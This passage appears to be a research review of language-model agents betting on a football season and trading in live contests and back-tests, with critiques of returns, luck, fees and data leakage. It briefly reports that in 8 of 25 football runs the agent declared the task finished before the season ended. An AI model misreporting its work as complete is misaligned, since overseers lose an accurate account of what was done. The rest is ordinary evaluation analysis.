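| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and progress in forecasting suggests they would lose less. It is harder to guess whether they would make a profit, because bookmakers' odds are harder to beat than they look. A person with two years' experience of football models and a week to prepare earned 5.1 per cent from only 39 bets, with a strategy that had a 38 per cent chance of losing money by that person's own probabilities. A deep-learning researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3 per cent.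 A well-known statistical method from 1997 lost 15.4 per cent but still did better than three of the five language models.

### Why the bettors adapted poorly

The models' predictions were less accurate than the odds, and the season differed from earlier ones in ways that made old data misleading. Matches averaged 3.28 goals, up from a historical average of 2.67, and 22 per cent were draws, down from the usual 26. One GLM-5 run assumed a fixed 25 per cent chance of a draw. It correctly identified this assumption as a cause of its losses in three separate reviews but never fixed it.

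Three teams had just been promoted from a lower division. One of them, Luton Town, had not played in the top division since 1992, so the league records contained none of its matches. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way of handling promoted teams. In another GLM-5 run, the agent noticed the problem with Luton on the first day and stopped betting on its matches, but kept betting freely on the other two promoted teams.

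Grady and colleagues write that most runs never updated their statistical models after the season started, although they count only 7 of 25 in their own list of failures. Runs that kept retraining lost 11.1 per cent on average, partly adaptive runs 49.6 per cent and static runs 70.0 per cent. The fully adaptive runs they name all used GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, the two strongest models, so retraining may explain only part of the difference.

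The agents changed strategy less often than they retrained. One Claude run cut its stakes after several losses, and another began to blend its own predictions with the bookmakers'. One GPT-5.4 run concluded that it couldn't beat the odds and bet pennies for the rest of the season. This was sensible, and it would also be close to the best response for a bettor that had lost its edge because the league changed.

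Other agents worked out the right approach but didn't follow it. One Kimi run wrote a correct program for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, never used it, and ended by accidentally betting 98 per cent of its remaining money on a single match. In 8 of the 25 runs, the agent declared the task finished before the season ended.

The test's rules may have made some agents more rigid. Because the models' training data probably included information about the 2023–24 season, the researchers told them to follow a systematic strategy rather than intuition, or they would lose all their money. In one run, Claude reasoned that its apparent advantage on a Burnley match was implausible, then bet anyway on the basis of its statistical model. In a real market, no such rule would have stopped it from using its judgement.

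All 25 runs also faced the same match results, so one unusual season could have hurt them all. When the researchers reshuffled the daily results of the Claude runs 50,000 times, about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit. The odds reflected late news about injuries and line-ups that the agents didn't receive. They also included a margin of 5.3 per cent, and a smaller margin would have reduced the losses.

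Better instructions helped more than extra reading. Giving Claude more than 30 research papers didn't improve its results with either of two sets of supporting software. In three other runs, agents received the checklist that betting experts had written to grade the strategies, which included items such as special treatment for promoted teams. The agents lost only 0.7 per cent on average, even though they didn't follow the whole checklist. Much of the original loss therefore seems to come from poor planning, which developers may be able to fix.

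### Contests with live prices

Several groups have tested language models in live markets, where the models can't have read about the prices beforehand. In the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research firm Nof1, six models traded cryptocurrencies with 10,000 dollars each. The season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Qwen gained 22.3 per cent, DeepSeek made a small profit and the other four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 62 per cent.

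The ranking does not show how widely the models' returns swung. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by 27 October, but a week or so later their profits were down to 2,232 and 489 dollars. Fees were also large. Qwen paid 1,654 dollars, and Gemini, which made 238 trades, paid 1,331. The contest also made little use of the models' ability to read, since the inputs described in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* were mainly prices, trading volumes and technical indicators.

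*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models news as well as prices. For 50 trading days from August to October 2025, each model divided an imaginary portfolio among 15 large U.S. stocks and cash, and another among bets on Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of events. All 21 gained between 1.8 and 6.3 per cent in stocks, but 17 lost money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best stock return but lost 34 per cent on Polymarket.

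When every model gains, the most likely explanation is that the stocks went up. To test whether the agents' decisions were more than guesses, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each decision had taken effect some days late. On Polymarket, delays reduced returns by about 2 per cent. In stocks, a two-day delay made almost no difference, so there is little sign that the agents profited there from reacting quickly to news. When stocks fell sharply on 10 October, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least because it held a lot of cash, but it had the second-lowest stock return of the 21 models over the whole period.

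Comparing an agent's results with those of buying and holding the same asset helps distinguish a good policy from a good market. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *When Agents Trade*, using a live test called Agent Market Arena. They paired four agent designs with five language models, and each of the 20 combinations traded four assets in August and September 2025. Their detailed results don't match their conclusion that the agents consistently outperformed buying and holding.

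| Asset | Return from holding | Combinations that beat holding, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla shares | 46.9% | 0 |
| Ethereum | 18.6% | 5 |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% | 2 |
| BioMarin shares | −6.9% | 16 |

The agents did well mainly on the one asset that fell, where they could beat holding it just by staying out of the market. All five successes on Ethereum came from a single design, which earned exactly 39.66 per cent with each of the five models, so they are effectively one result. The same design lost 29 per cent on Tesla. Qian and colleagues also infer that an agent's design matters more than its language model. That may be true, but a design that earns the same return with every model makes the models look less important than they would be in an agent that used them more.

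Neither of these two tests deducted trading fees in its formula for returns.

### How much a few weeks can show

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes the latest contest, in which ten newer models traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index for six weeks from April 2026. Each started with 100,000 dollars, and returns ranged from 9.9 per cent for Qwen to −15.1 per cent for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, but trading more didn't lead to higher returns.

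Luck could produce a gap of 25 percentage points. If ten traders have no skill and their results are independent, the best and worst will differ by about three standard deviations on average. A gap of 25 points therefore requires a standard deviation of only about 8 per cent over six weeks, or 1.5 per cent a day, which is easy to reach when trading currencies with borrowed money.

The Sharpe ratio gives a rough idea of how long a convincing test would take. It is a strategy's average return above what a safe investment would pay, divided by the standard deviation of its returns, usually on a yearly scale. After $Y$ years of trading, the estimated ratio has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{Y}$. A good strategy with a true ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years for that ratio to be two standard errors above zero. After 17 days, the standard error is about 4.6.

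The rankings also changed from one test to the next. DeepSeek was one of two winners in Alpha Arena and came last in Hong Kong, while Kimi K2.5 did worst in the football test but was among the three best currency traders. This doesn't prove that the rankings were random, because the versions and markets differed, but it means that winning one test gives an investor little reason to choose a model. HKU Business School itself warns against treating six weeks of trading as a measure of long-term ability.

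Live contests are better at revealing large, repeated mistakes, such as paying too much in fees, than at measuring adaptation. An agent's final return combines the periods when conditions changed with all the others. Organizers could test adaptation directly by recording when conditions changed and how long each agent took to respond.

### Back-tests that contain the answers

A back-test, which runs a strategy on past data, can cover many years with little effort. But a language model may have been trained on text that reports the outcomes. In the football test, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 0–3 to Manchester City, then said it had to rely on its statistical model instead. Grady and colleagues found no sign that agents used such knowledge to their advantage. If some did, their true ability was even lower than their results suggest.

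The same problem inflates the profit that a back-test reports. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, reviewed 12 trading systems that each combine several language-model agents, and two that use a single agent. They cite a benchmark that used stock prices from March to July 2025 to avoid the problem. Most language-model agents in that benchmark failed to beat buying and holding.

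Choosing a favourable period can mislead just as badly. FinMem, a single agent, reportedly earned 23 per cent on Microsoft shares. When other researchers tested it over a slightly different period and deducted trading costs, it lost 22 per cent. The period and the costs changed together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Costs alone can be decisive for an agent that trades every day. At 0.1 per cent per purchase or sale, one trade a day for 250 days costs about 25 per cent of the amount in each trade.

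Another system, TradingAgents, reported Sharpe ratios between 5.6 and 8.2 from January to March 2024, when the three stocks it traded were rising strongly. The standard error over three months is about 2, so day-to-day luck probably doesn't explain these results. But that calculation assumes that future days will resemble the tested ones. An agent that followed the rising trend could get the same ratios and then lose money when the trend reversed.

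Nguyen and Pham propose five minimum standards: test on data from after the model's training, include companies that later failed, report results for several separate periods, deduct costs, and cover more than one market regime. None of the eight systems with published trading results met more than two of these standards.

The way developers choose validation days can inflate an agent's scores. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reports on agents that ranked futures contracts by expected return. In 26 of 28 runs, scores on randomly chosen days exceeded those on a private test by more than 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The gap was smaller when the validation days came after the training days. One likely reason is that a random validation day often falls between two training days from the same regime, so the agent doesn't have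 to cope with a new one.

### When news signals don't help a trading policy

A language model can also supply information to an ordinary learned policy instead of making the trades. In *When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026), a language model read each day's news and company filings and scored them for qualities such as optimism, importance and contradiction. A separate policy learned from 2023 and 2024 data to trade 21 stocks using these scores and prices. Yang then tested the policy on the two halves of 2025, the first disrupted by new tariffs and the second calmer. The table gives average Sharpe ratios over five training runs.

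| Policy's inputs | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Prices and news scores | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Prices and economic indicators | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| All three | −0.27 | 1.04 |

In the first half of 2025, the policy with news scores did worse than the one that saw only prices. Yang suggests that news about individual companies became a distraction when tariffs were moving the whole market. In the calmer half, all three kinds of extra information appeared to help, but a fund of large U.S. companies did better than any of the policies, with a ratio of 1.76.

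The differences are too uncertain to settle the question, because results varied widely between training runs and none of the differences in the first half was statistically significant. It is also doubtful that the signals were still valid when they failed. Yang chose the model's prompt by how well the resulting scores predicted returns in January 2025, but in February the relationship between scores and returns was slightly negative.

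The policy's training data may also have contained some hindsight. The language model that scored the news from 2023 and 2024 dates from July 2025, so its own training text probably covered many events of those years. That knowledge could have influenced its scores, even though it received only news available on the day. A policy trained on such scores would learn to rely on them too heavily, and would perform worse once the model had to score news whose consequences were not in its training text.
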